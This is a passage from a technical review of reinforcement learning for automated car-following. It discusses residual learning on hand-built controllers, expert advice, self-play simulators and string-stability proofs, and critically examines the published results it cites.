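The budget matters because requests to the expert may not become rarer on their own. Abouelazm and colleagues expect them to do so as the learner gains confidence. That holds while the learner's uncertainty is falling, but once it levels off, about one value in ten still exceeds the 90th percentile of recent values and triggers a request, however competent the learner is.

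They tested the policies at three junctions that were not in the training set. The table gives success and failure rates at 75 and 100 per cent of the simulator's maximum traffic. A run fails if the vehicle collides, leaves the road or runs out of time.

| Commitment and cooldown, budget | Success, 75% traffic | Failure, 75% traffic | Success, 100% traffic | Failure, 100% traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
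| No advice | 67.0% | 33.0% | 55.3% | 44.0% |
| 1 and 1 steps, 50% | 67.3% | 32.7% | 52.7% | 47.2% |
| 5 and 5 steps, 25% | 69.4% | 30.6% | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| 5 and 5 steps, 50% | 73.5% | 26.4% | 60.7% | 39.2% |
| 5 and 5 steps, 75% | 64.2% | 35.8% | 47.1% | 52.9% |

Single-step advice was no better than none. Too large an advice budget was worse than none, which Abouelazm and colleagues attribute to over-reliance on the expert. Letting the learner end its commitment to the expert early, once its own action looked better than the expert's, repaired most of the damage. With a 75 per cent budget and 75 per cent traffic, this raised success from 64.2 to 72.1 per cent, but with a 50 per cent budget it made results slightly worse.

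The best setting gains 5 to 7 percentage points over no advice. Each setting had three training runs, with standard deviations of about 3 to 7 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Failure rates of 26 to 39 per cent are still far too high for driving on real roads. The Traffic Manager is absent at deployment, but the learner's uncertainty estimate is still available. When Abouelazm and colleagues used it to brake the car to a stop in risky situations, success in the densest traffic rose from 60.7 to 67.2 per cent, a slightly larger gain than the advice had produced.

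Interventions can also be triggered by measured danger instead of uncertainty. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher that takes over a lane-changing car when time gaps to nearby vehicles become too short, and intervenes less as the learner's safety record improves. Crashes fell by 75 per cent compared with PPO under a safety constraint, and average speed rose by 6.9 per cent. The teacher is itself a policy learned on a simpler simulated road, so the result is little evidence of how well a hand-built expert would do.

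### Fading out the base of a learned correction

Residual learning can also end without its hand-built part. Trumpp and colleagues call their method attenuated residual policy optimisation. It starts as a hand-built controller with a learned correction and gradually removes the controller:

average action = (1 − α)·base action + network output

The factor α, unrelated to SAC's, rises from 0 to 1 over the first quarter of training. From then on the network drives alone.

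Each reduction changes the car's behaviour even if the network's weights stay the same. With 15 simulated cars driving 1,024 steps per round, the fade takes about 41 rounds, so each round removes roughly 2.5 per cent of the base. Trumpp and colleagues collect the driving data first, then raise α, then update the network. PPO compares the probability of each recorded action under the new policy with its probability when the car took it. Raising α after collecting the data changes only the first probability, so the update that improves the driving also compensates for the missing part of the base. Training was less stable when they raised α before collecting the data.

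The task was to race one-tenth-scale cars around a track without other traffic. The base is the Stanley controller, which follows a precomputed racing line and needs the car's position on a map. The network uses only a laser scanner and measurements of the car's own motion. The table gives times for five laps in simulation, including a 5-second penalty for each collision, averaged over five training runs.

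| Method | Time, 15 training tracks | Time, 6 new tracks | Collisions per lap, new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley controller alone | 53.9 s | 53.7 s | 0 |
| PPO from scratch | 49.9 s | 51.8 s | 0.07 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 48.3 s | 50.4 s | 0.06 |
| Permanent base plus correction | 49.8 s | 58.0 s | 0.22 |
| Faded base | 46.2 s | 47.1 s | 0 |

Removing the base saved 3.6 seconds on the training tracks and 10.9 on the new ones. The saving on the new tracks falls to 5 seconds without one track where the permanent base led to more than one collision per lap. On the training tracks, the permanent base ended up no faster than PPO from scratch, but both methods that began with a base crashed far less often during training.

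Slower fades gave results closer to those of the permanent base, which supports Trumpp and colleagues' view that the base helps early in training but hinders it later. The finished network also needs no map or position estimate. It drove a real scaled car without further training, completing five laps in 30.5 seconds, compared with 34.4 for PPO trained from scratch.

Trumpp and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up the explicit constraints of classical control, which engineers can verify. This loss may matter more in traffic than on a racetrack. The racing reward measures progress and collisions directly, so training favoured keeping whatever useful behaviour the base supplied. A car-following base may also damp traffic waves, and if the reward does not measure damping, nothing in training favours preserving it as the base fades.

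### The ways of joining prior and learner

The table compares these four methods with the added corrections and learned parameters described earlier. Overriding the prior here means that the car can learn to choose any acceleration within its physical limits, whatever the prior recommends.

| Method | Is the prior active at deployment? | Can the learner override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Added correction, no cap | Yes | Yes, it can cancel the prior completely |
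| Added correction, capped | Yes | Only up to the cap |
| Learned gains | Yes, as the formula | Only as far as the formula and the permitted gains allow |
| Learned time gap | Yes, as the formula | Only by changing the desired gap, within its limits |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | No | Yes, from the first update of the second stage |
| Fading penalty | No | At a cost while the penalty lasts, freely afterwards |
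| Expert advice | No | Not while the expert is driving, freely otherwise |
| Faded base | No | Yes, and by the end there is no prior to override |

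## Why a prior reduces the training data needed

A hand-built controller, or prior, gives the learner a better starting policy. If the controller's formula already produces the steep part of the response, the network also has a smoother function to learn. These benefits can occur separately. A network that first imitates an expert gets the better start but still has to represent the whole policy, while one that learns a correction to a permanent controller may also get the smoother function. Engineers can also use the same physics to build a traffic model that generates extra training experience, which can help even a learner without a prior.

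### A better starting policy

Starting from a prior saves the interactions a random network would need to reach the prior's level of performance. It does not guarantee any benefit beyond that level. A fair comparison of learning curves therefore also shows the performance of the hand-built controller alone, as a horizontal line. Without that line, a learner that starts near the top and hardly improves can look very efficient.

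Sheng and colleagues offer a proof that a physics-based controller starts closer to the optimum than a random network. The proof assumes that the controller has the higher expected return, then subtracts both returns from the best possible return to conclude that the controller's shortfall is smaller. This only restates the assumption, which is usually reasonable but has to be checked for each task.

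Their second theorem states that the controller and the learned correction together can come arbitrarily close to the optimal policy. It relies on the ability of a large enough network to approximate any continuous function, including the difference between the optimal policy and the controller. The same argument works for a network with no prior, so it cannot explain why adding a prior would help.

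### A smoother function left to learn

Suppose the best acceleration rises by 0.70 m/s² for every extra metre of gap, and the linear rule already supplies 0.62. The network then has to learn a slope of only 0.08. Liang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Theory Foundation of Physics-Enhanced Residual Learning*, turn this intuition into theorems. Their measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

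|f(s) − f(s′)| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖

holds for every pair of states s and s′. They assume that the residual, meaning the target minus the physics model, has a smaller Lipschitz constant than the target itself. They also assume that the learner's loss on the residual has a lower upper bound, c. Three results follow.

The first concerns the size of the network. A small network with the common ReLU activation draws a curve out of straight pieces, and more pieces take more parameters. To keep the total error on an interval from a to b below ε, it is enough to have

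L·(b − a)² / (4ε)

pieces, so a smaller L lowers the number. The second result concerns training steps. After T steps of gradient descent with step size η, the average distance from the minimum is at most

B²/(2ηT) + η·L²/2

where B limits how far from the minimum the search can be. The third result concerns data, and here the number of samples sufficient for a given accuracy grows with c². Halving the bound on the loss cuts that number to a quarter.

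Liang and colleagues illustrate all three with the target cos x − sin x for x between 0 and 10. The physics model is cos x, which leaves −sin x for the network to learn.

| | Full target, cos x − sin x | Residual, −sin x |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 |
| Straight pieces for an error of 0.001 | 134 | 113 |
| Gradient steps to converge | 71 | 57 |
| Estimation error, 10 samples | 0.198 | 0.111 |
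| Estimation error, 1,000 samples | 0.132 | 0.034 |
| Estimation error, 100,000 samples | 0.048 | 0.015 |

The residual has a lower error than the full target in every row, and its error with 1,000 samples is lower than the target's with 100,000. But the example supports the theorems less well than the table suggests. The formula for the number of pieces gives about 35,400 for the target and 25,000 for the residual, hundreds of times more than either curve needs. It also predicts that the residual needs 29 per cent fewer pieces than the target, but the actual figure is about 16 per cent. Both curves are sine waves of the same frequency, and the target is √2 times taller. The number of pieces needed for a smooth wave grows with the square root of its height, so the target needs about 1.19 times as many pieces (the fourth root of 2), which means the residual needs about 16 per cent fewer.

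Gradient descent took 71 and 57 steps to find the lowest points of the two curves. These counts have little bearing on training a network, where the learner adjusts weights to reduce its prediction error. The steepness of the curve does not affect the size of the moves, because the step size of 1/(10L) cancels it. The fixed tolerance can explain about three of the 14 steps between the two counts, and the rest must come from where each search started relative to its lowest point.

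A smaller bound also does not prove that the requirement is smaller. For example, if the target is 2x and a physics model predicts 2x − sin x, the model's error never exceeds 1. The residual, sin x, has half the target's Lipschitz constant, but it takes many linear pieces to approximate, while the target is a straight line and needs only one.

A bad prior increases the training data needed. If the physics model in the example had the wrong sign and predicted −cos x, the residual would be 2 cos x − sin x. This wave has a Lipschitz constant of √5, or about 2.24, and needs roughly 26 per cent more pieces than the target did without physics. A car-following rule can be a good prior in one region and a bad one in another. Near the desired gap, the linear rule may supply most of the right response. Far behind the leader, a car should accelerate at a constant moderate rate, so the network has to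 learn a slope of −0.62 to cancel the slope of the linear rule.

Liang and colleagues also tested prediction on recorded car-following from a Swedish test track. A network received three seconds of driving and predicted the follower's next acceleration, either directly or as a correction to the IDM. The version with the IDM was more accurate at every network size, and its error fell faster in training, averaged over 20 runs. Its advantage was largest below 100 training samples and had nearly disappeared beyond 150. The IDM's five parameters had already been fitted to recorded trajectories, and the paper does not report how many. If that fit used more data than the network received, part of the saving comes from not counting the data used to fit the IDM.

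These results all concern prediction, where every training example comes with the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the network has to infer the correct acceleration from rewards, in states that depend on its own driving. The prior also doesn't directly make the critic's task easier, because the critic estimates the value of the car's full driving behavior, with no formula subtracted from that value. A smoother residual may still make the actor's task easier, but the theorems do not prove this, and Liang and colleagues leave control to future work.

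### Extra practice from a traffic model

Model-based reinforcement learning needs fewer interactions with the environment because it learns a model of the environment and trains the policy in that model. Sheng and colleagues use physics in both the model and the policy. Their policy adds a correction, trained with TRPO, to PI with saturation, the wave-damping controller from the ring-road experiments. Their model combines the IDM with the learned correction described earlier, and predicts both traffic and rewards.

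Training repeats four steps:

1. The car drives in the traffic simulator, which stands in for the real road, and stores what happened.
2. The network in the traffic model learns from this data where the IDM was wrong.
3. The traffic model starts from stored states and simulates k steps of further driving.
4. TRPO updates the correction using both kinds of data.

The number of steps k matters because each prediction starts from the last one, so errors accumulate. Sheng and colleagues shorten the simulated drives when the model is inaccurate:

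k = min(500, 2/ε), rounded down

where ε is the model error. An error of 0.01 allows 200 steps and an error of 0.1 allows 20.

The rule comes from a bound on how much worse a policy can do on the road than in the model. One term of that bound is 2·R·k·ε/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward in one step. No two policies can differ by more than 2·R/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if k·ε is below 1. Under the published settings, k·ε is at least 1 for every error between 0.002 and 1. Shortening the drives is still sensible, but the bound gives no useful guarantee about the result unless the model is almost perfect. The accompanying theorem also assumes that the network's correction becomes accurate during training.

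Predicting traffic is a supervised task, so the argument about smoother functions applies to this model more directly than to the policy. On 262,630 simulated data points, the network that corrected the IDM learned faster than one that predicted everything itself, and had lower error at every training set size.

### Results on three roads

Sheng and colleagues tested the whole method on three simulated roads. The first was a single-lane ring, 220 to 270 metres long, with 22 vehicles, one of them automated. The second was a figure-eight with 14 vehicles, one of them automated, whose two loops cross at a junction without signals. The third was a 700-metre motorway with a slip road, where 10 per cent of the motorway vehicles were automated. All other vehicles followed the IDM, with random noise added to their acceleration. Each automated vehicle observed its own speed and its gaps and relative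 speeds to the vehicles ahead and behind, and could accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s².

The reward was meant to favour a high average speed, long enough time gaps and gentle acceleration. The first term as printed grows when traffic is slower, which is presumably a misprint. The table shows averages over three training runs with different random seeds. Speeds are in m/s, with the standard deviation in brackets.

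| Method | Ring: reward | Ring: speed | Figure-eight: reward | Figure-eight: speed | Merge: reward | Merge: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1,699 | 3.42 (0.55) | 542 | 1.84 (1.43) | 420 | 15.26 (2.46) |
| PPO | 1,057 | 3.43 (0.75) | 229 | 1.60 (1.20) | 415 | 14.67 (2.77) |
| SAC | 1,049 | 3.24 (0.38) | 436 | 2.30 (1.94) | 450 | 16.47 (2.38) |
| Full method | 1,754 | 4.04 (0.48) | 863 | 6.41 (2.04) | 493 | 17.44 (2.22) |

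The full method has the highest reward and speed on every road. Its final reward is 3 per cent higher than TRPO's on the ring, 17 per cent higher at the merge and 59 per cent higher on the figure-eight. Its reward also rose sooner than the other methods', which is the direct evidence that it needs less training data.

The evidence on smoothness is mixed. On the figure-eight, the full method ends with the largest speed variation of the four learners, although Sheng and colleagues take SAC's rising variation on this road as a sign that SAC had not learned to smooth traffic. But traffic under the other three learners was barely moving, and relative to average speed, the full method's variation is 32 per cent, compared with 75 to 84 per cent for the others. On the ring, SAC has less variation than the full method in absolute terms, but the two are equal relative to average speed.

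In theory, the speed limit for steady traffic on the ring is about 4.1 m/s, which is how fast IDM drivers with the published parameters would travel if 22 cars of 5 metres each were evenly spaced around its 245 metres. The full method reaches 4.04 m/s, so it has recovered nearly all the speed lost to the waves.

It is unclear how much of this result required learning, because the main comparison omits PI with saturation on its own. That controller's published settings suit a ring of this size, so it might come close to 4 m/s without training. The space-time plots compare the method only with an automated car that follows the IDM, and Sheng and colleagues' project page compares it only with all-human traffic.

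Sheng and colleagues also give no collision figures. They explain that collisions were too rare to help tell the methods apart, even among the weaker learners, which tended to drive slowly. But the full method's collision rate would be the most useful to see, because that method sends traffic through an unsignalled junction about three times as fast as the others, in a car that can brake at no more than 1 m/s².

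### Which part of the method helped

Sheng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on the ring.

| Starting controller | Traffic model | Reward | Speed | Speed variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None (plain TRPO) | 1,699 | 3.42 m/s | 0.55 m/s |
| None | Network only | 1,717 | 3.55 m/s | 0.73 m/s |
| None | IDM and network | 1,633 | 3.53 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| PI with saturation | IDM and network | 1,754 | 4.04 m/s | 0.48 m/s |

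Adding only the IDM to the traffic model made traffic smoother but lowered the final reward by 84 compared with plain TRPO. Adding the hand-built starting controller then raised the reward by 120 and produced most of the gain in speed. On these figures, the better starting policy matters most. However, the differences are only a few per cent, and the table gives no spread for the three runs.

Final reward also does not measure data efficiency. During training, plain TRPO improved most slowly, and the version with a network-only model improved faster but erratically. The traffic model may therefore have reduced the number of interactions needed without improving the final policy. Sheng and colleagues did not test the fifth variant needed to settle this, which would use PI with saturation but no traffic model.

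The conditions were unusually favorable to the traffic model. The simulated humans follow the IDM, and the learner's model is built on the same formula, so the network had little to correct apart from random noise. With real drivers, the IDM would be wrong more often and the simulated practice would be less useful.

Two further experiments are harder to interpret. With SAC in place of TRPO, the method earned 34 per cent more reward than plain SAC, and with PPO it reportedly earned 483 per cent more than plain PPO. Plain PPO scored 1,057 in the main table, so a 483 per cent increase would give about 6,200, more than three times the best result on the ring. The 483 per cent figure must refer to a different baseline or scale. The method also learned faster than the others with 5, 11 and 22 vehicles on the ring. Sheng and colleagues call this transferability, but the results are learning curves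 at each density, so they do not show how a policy trained at one density drives at another.

The full method needed fewer interactions but more computing time. It took about 37 per cent longer to train than plain TRPO, though slightly less time than PPO or SAC. If training time is spread evenly over the steps, the method saves time only if it reaches a given performance in less than 73 per cent of TRPO's steps. The extra computing time would be worthwhile on a road, where every interaction costs money and carries risk. In a simulator, whether it is worthwhile depends on how fast the simulator runs.

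### Learning without a prior when simulation is cheap

Some simulators now run so fast that reducing the number of training interactions hardly matters. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy from random weights, with no hand-built controller and no recordings of human driving. They used self-play, in which copies of the same network control all the road users and learn from interacting with one another. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It costs less than $8,000, based on the stated rate of less than $5 per million kilometres.

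In one Gigaflow test, several motorway lanes narrow to one, and all the vehicles have to merge. After 100 million steps of training, the vehicles still left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward, avoided collisions and sometimes changed lanes. After 100 billion, they all merged reliably. A hand-built car-following rule could have supplied much of what the policy learned in the first billion steps, but Gigaflow simulates 4.4 billion steps an hour, so the rule would have saved perhaps 14 minutes. One real car would need more than nine years of continuous driving to complete the same billion steps.

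Training at large scale still needed engineering knowledge. The reward has separate terms for factors such as goals, collisions, lane position, direction, comfort and red lights, and its term for moving forward served partly to speed up early training. The simulator randomises the weights of these terms, so that some drivers are cautious and others run red lights. It also makes some drivers inattentive or lets them brake for no reason. The reward and the simulated traffic therefore contain knowledge that a prior would put into the controller.

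The later paper *TerraZero* (2026) describes a simulator that handles about 1.3 million agent-steps a second and a training recipe that explicitly trades sample efficiency for efficient use of computing. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) put the speed of current simulators at 300,000 to 20 million steps a second on one consumer graphics card, compared with 2,000 in an earlier driving study they cite. That is 150 to 10,000 times faster, a far larger factor than any saving Sheng and colleagues obtained from a prior.

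### Hand-designed and learned planners on nuPlan

The nuPlan benchmark allows a direct comparison with hand-designed driving. It tests a planner, the program that chooses a car's path and speed, on short scenes from recorded traffic in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In the version Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used, the other vehicles react to the car by following the IDM. The score, from 0 to 100, accounts for collisions the car caused, whether it stayed on the road, its progress, time to collision, compliance with speed limits, and comfort.

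The self-play policy trained on 9,500 years of driving in self-play and scored 93.8 on the nuPlan benchmark without any training on nuPlan data. The best earlier planner designed for the benchmark scored 92.2. PDM-Hybrid, one of those earlier planners, combines an IDM-based planner with a learned correction for the later part of the path, and it came within two points of the self-play policy.

Neither approach has much room left to improve on this test. The self-play policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. The benchmark ignores red-light violations by the car under test. Its scenes last at most about 14 seconds, which is too short to show whether a planner damps or amplifies a stop-and-go wave.

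### Where self-play still needs guidance

A smaller attempt at the same approach did much worse. For *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies for eight to ten days, using a single graphics processor and a map of Tartu, Estonia. One policy gathered 630 years of driving and the other 57. On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, they scored 17 to 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for the Gigaflow policy. The amount of experience is only one possible reason for the lower scores, because the networks were also a tenth of the size and the maps and rewards differed.

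Many of the failures came from gaps in the reward. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others arose because the two simulators define a violation differently. The cars had also learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, no cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one encounter.

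More practice against copies of itself may not correct this, because the copies share the same habits. *SPACeR* (2025) therefore rewards a self-play policy for resembling a large model of human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues found that much less human data can be enough. They trained one network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving, then trained a second by self-play for 20 billion steps, with a penalty for behaving differently from the first. The only other rewards were +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

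The tests used replayed human drivers, who do not react to the car. Plain self-play caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes, and self-play with the penalty in 0.7 per cent. With the penalty, however, the share of scenes in which the car left the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, so the overall success rate stayed at about 97 per cent. Both versions used 20 billion steps, so the prior, here learned from people rather than written by engineers, did not reduce the amount of simulated experience. It changed which of several workable ways of driving the policy learned.

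## How much of the controller's stability survives the learned part

A stability proof for a hand-built controller does not cover the correction that a network adds to it. The car may still be stable, depending mainly on how steeply the correction changes with the gap and the speeds.

### Adding the network's slopes to the gains

In nearly steady driving, the gap error and the speed difference are small. Over such a small range, a smooth network is almost a straight-line function of its inputs:

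correction ≈ b + α·(gap error) + β·(speed difference)

Replacing the network with this straight line is called linearising it. The slope α is the change in the correction per metre of gap error, and β is the change per metre per second of speed difference. Adding the correction to the linear rule gives another linear rule, with gains K_d + α and K_v + β. The constant b changes only the steady gap. For example, if α is zero, setting b to 0.3 m/s² shortens the gap by about half a metre.

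The string-stability condition for slow waves becomes

(K_d + α)·h² + 2·(K_v + β)·h ≥ 2

With the earlier gains of K_d = 0.62 and K_v = 0.37, a time gap of 1.5 seconds and no correction, the left side is 0.62·2.25 + 2·0.37·1.5 = 2.505, which exceeds the required 2 by 0.505. Each unit of α changes the left side by 2.25, so a correction breaks string stability if it weakens the gap response by more than 0.505/2.25 ≈ 0.22. With a time gap of 2 seconds, the left side exceeds 2 by 1.96, and the limit on the correction rises to 1.96/4 = 0.49.

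The network can also use up the surplus through its other inputs, which in PERPL include the car's own acceleration. If the network learns to oppose acceleration with a slope of −0.25, it divides both gains by 1.25, which is just enough to use up the surplus at 1.5 seconds. A reward for comfort could encourage such a slope. The table gives the most negative slope that the condition allows in each case, ignoring delays.

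| Input whose slope changes | Limit at 1.5 s | Limit at 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Gap error only | −0.22 | −0.49 |
| Speed difference only | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Gap error and speed difference equally | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| Own acceleration only | −0.25 | −0.98 |

A learned correction that strengthens the controller's response is less of a problem. With an actuator lag of 0.2 seconds and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the car would amplify faster oscillations only if the speed gain exceeded about 4.3.

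Most of the stability margin comes from the time gap. PERPL uses 2 seconds, so its network would have to remove about four fifths of the controller's response to the gap to break the stability condition if it changed nothing else. This may help explain why PERPL's cars still damped waves in simulation, although Long and colleagues do not publish the network's slopes.

### Measuring the slopes of a trained network

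The slopes of a trained network, which measure how its output changes with each input, are easy to compute using the same chain rule that training applies to the weights. *On the string stability of neural network-based car-following models* (2024) uses these slopes in a general stability test. The test searches for the network's steady states, replaces the network with a smooth approximation where necessary, computes the slopes and inserts them into a stability condition. The paper also derives a condition for networks that read several past time steps. For two published networks, one with memory and one without, the test agreed completely with simulation.

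In *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025), Wang, Jia and colleagues also used the slopes during training. Their network has no hand-built controller and learned from 10,000 driving situations in which a large language model had chosen the acceleration. One version was also penalized for slopes of the wrong sign, such as accelerating less when the gap grows. According to the paper, this version was locally stable but string unstable at every steady state.

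Wang and colleagues then added a penalty for violating the string-stability condition. With a large enough weight on this penalty, the network met the condition at every steady state they examined. They also simulated a line of 100 cars travelling at 5 m/s, whose leader slowed by 1.5 m/s and then recovered. The disturbance grew along the line with the network trained without the penalty and shrank with the one trained with it. The network trained with the penalty also reproduced recorded human trajectories slightly better, with an error of 5.59 compared with 5.83.

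A network can therefore learn string stability without a hand-built controller, as long as its slopes are measured during training. The same penalty could be applied to a combined controller, using the slopes of its summed output. The penalty would not guarantee string stability, because training can produce a controller that incurs a small penalty but gains more reward elsewhere, so the trained controller would still need the string stability test.

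### What the slopes miss

Slopes at a steady state describe only small departures from it. A network might have a gap slope of −0.1 near the desired gap and −0.6 when the car is three metres too far back. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, it would pass the test but could still amplify a wave that opens gaps three metres too wide. Checking the slopes at more points helps, but the effective gains change as the car moves between those points, and this can destabilise the car even if each set of gains would be stable when held constant.

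Hand-built formulas have this problem too. In *Nonlinear string stability analysis of car-following models*, Montanino, Zaccaria and Punzo (2024) sampled parameters for the IDM and kept those that passed a linear string-stability test. They then simulated lines of identical cars behind a leader that braked harder and harder. With one of two braking patterns, 14 to 17 per cent of these lines amplified the disturbance once it was large enough. None did so when the leader braked more gently than 0.6 m/s², but ordinary driving includes much harder braking.

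When Montanino and colleagues gave the drivers a perception delay of one second or more, all the lines amplified large disturbances, and almost all had a collision. They seem to have applied the linear test before adding the delay. A test that included the delay might have rejected many of these lines, so the results without delay are better evidence of what linear analysis misses.

*Connected Vehicle Experiments on Virtual Rings* (Szaksz, Molnar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with three real cars on a straight road. The automated car at the front received the position and speed of the last car by radio and responded as if that car were ahead of it, which closed the line into a virtual ring. At one setting of the hand-built controller, the cars recovered after a driver tapped the brake, but a slightly harder tap 25 seconds later started an oscillation that did not die out.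 A linear analysis leaves out the controller's limits on acceleration and desired speed. When the automated car also responded to the middle car, the oscillations died out even with a setting that had sustained them before.

### Why a cap on the correction is not enough

A cap limits the size of the correction but not its slope. Suppose the network outputs −0.5 times the gap error, capped at ±1 m/s². With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the gap gain falls from 0.62 to 0.12, and the left side of the string condition falls to 1.38. The car then amplifies slow waves by up to 3.8 per cent, at a period of about 35 seconds.

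The cap does not prevent this. If the leader's speed oscillates by 1 m/s at that period, the follower's gap error oscillates by about 0.6 metres, so the correction peaks at 0.3 m/s². After 20 such cars, the oscillation has grown to 2.1 m/s, but the correction in the last car peaks at only about 0.6 m/s². Slow waves involve very gentle accelerations, only 0.18 m/s² for the leader here, so any cap high enough for the network to make useful corrections would probably also let it amplify these waves. Lowering the cap to 0.1 m/s² would limit full amplification to waves of up to about 0.3 m/s, but the network could then correct very little.

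Conversely, a large correction can leave string stability intact. A constant correction of 2 m/s² has no slope, so the car damps small waves as before. But the car follows 3.2 metres closer than intended, so an intended standstill gap of 4 metres shrinks to 0.8 metres.

A cap on the network's correction limits how far the car can depart from the hand-built controller's behaviour. In the idealised car with a 1.5-second time gap, a cap of 1 m/s² keeps the following distance within about 1.65 metres of what the linear rule would have kept behind the same leader, whatever the network outputs. This limit comes from adding up the effects of the worst possible sequence of corrections, and it scales with the cap. It applies to only one follower, because the next car's leader may itself have departed from the hand-built behaviour, so the possible departure grows along the line.

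Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, use a cap for this purpose on a six-joint robot arm. A conventional controller moves the arm and estimates disturbances such as friction, and a network corrects what the estimate misses. They derive the cap from input-to-state stability, which means that a bounded disturbance can produce only a bounded error. The cap varies with the arm's state and keeps the tracking error within a proven bound whatever the network outputs. On the real arm, the correction reduced tracking error by 27.8 per cent, and by 38.0 per cent under a base vibration that was absent from training. This bound may be a sufficient guarantee for a robot arm because, unlike a car in traffic, it has no line of followers to pass its errors to.

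Limiting a learned policy's slopes, or how sharply its outputs change with its inputs, gives a different kind of guarantee. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, showed how to compute ranges for these slopes that keep the whole system stable. The system has to be close to a stable linear one before the policy is added, and in a car a hand-built controller can provide that stability. If a network becomes too steep during training, their method scales down its weights. They tested it on formation flying and power-grid frequency control.

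The proof shows only that the ratio of output energy to input energy is finite. A car that amplified every 1 m/s oscillation to 3 m/s would meet that requirement without being string stable. String stability therefore requires stricter slope limits than those that only keep the car stable.

### The small-gain theorem

The small-gain theorem gives a simple way to prove that a network cannot destabilise a controller. It treats the car and the network as two systems in a loop. An extra acceleration causes errors in the car's gap and speed. The network takes those errors as input and outputs a correction, which is another extra acceleration.

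A system's gain here is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size, where size is the square root of a signal's total energy over time. Let γd be the gain from an extra acceleration to the car's errors under the hand-built controller, and γm the gain from those errors to the network's correction. Each trip around the loop multiplies a signal's size by at most γd·γm. If this product is below 1, each trip adds less than the last and the total stays finite.

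For the linear rule with K_d = 0.62, K_v = 0.37 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, γd is 1.80, counting both the gap error and the speed difference. With a network gain of 0.3, the product is 0.54. A disturbance of size 1 then causes errors of at most

1.80·(1 + 0.54 + 0.54² + …) = 1.80 / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 3.9

Without the network, the limit is 1.80. The theorem has to cover the worst case, in which every correction increases the error, although the network may well reduce errors in practice.

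For the same reason, the theorem can fail to cover harmless networks. It proves stability here for any network gain below 1/1.80 ≈ 0.56. A correction that strengthens the gap response by 0.6 exceeds this limit but still leaves the car stable, because it acts in the same direction as the hand-built response. The limit is fairly accurate for corrections that weaken the response, since a gap slope of −0.62 would cancel the hand-built response completely.

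Unlike a cap, a gain limit restricts the correction in proportion to the error, so a small error can produce only a small correction. But it does not secure string stability by itself. For example, a correction of −0.3 times the gap error has a gain of 0.3, so by the theorem the car settles behind a steady leader. But the correction also lowers the gap gain to 0.32, and the sum in the string condition is then 0.72 + 1.11 = 1.83, below the required 2.

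### A platoon controller with a proof

Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar (2026), in *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees*, apply the small-gain theorem to a line of automated vehicles. Their controller has three parts:

1. A linear nominal controller keeps a time gap of 1 second and also uses the control signal of the vehicle ahead. Its gains come from conditions that ensure both local and string stability without the network.
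2. An observer compares the measured acceleration with the prediction of a simple vehicle model. It attributes the difference to disturbances, such as a wrong estimate of the vehicle's mass, and compensates for them.
3. A recurrent equilibrium network corrects part of what the observer misses. This type of network has an internal memory, and a condition on its weights can limit its gain.

Delgado and colleagues train the network on stored drives, then move its weights to the nearest values that satisfy the gain condition. The limit γm therefore holds whatever the training data and the reward were. If γd·γm is below 1, the proof shows that a single vehicle is stable and that its error is at most

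γd·(1 + γm) / (1 − γd·γm)

times the disturbance that the observer misses. The factor 1 + γm is there because the network also reads the nominal model's prediction error, which contains the same disturbance. With the earlier values of 1.80 and 0.3, this limit is 5.1.

String stability needs a separate condition:

γm·(g_ξ·γ₁ + g_ω) < 1

Here g_ω measures how strongly a vehicle's errors respond to corrections in that vehicle and the one directly ahead, and g_ξ measures how strongly they respond to the control signal received from the vehicle ahead. The constant γ₁ bounds the combined effect of corrections and disturbances throughout the line on any vehicle's control signal. It stays finite however long the line is, because the nominal controller damps these effects as they travel back.

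Delgado and colleagues do not publish the values of these constants, but their controller gains allow a rough check, because the response to a constant disturbance gives a minimum for each constant. With these minimums, the single-vehicle proof can hold only if γm is below about 0.53, and the string-stability proof only if it is below about 0.12. The true limits may be lower. A designer who checked only γd·γm could therefore allow a network gain several times too large for the string-stability proof.

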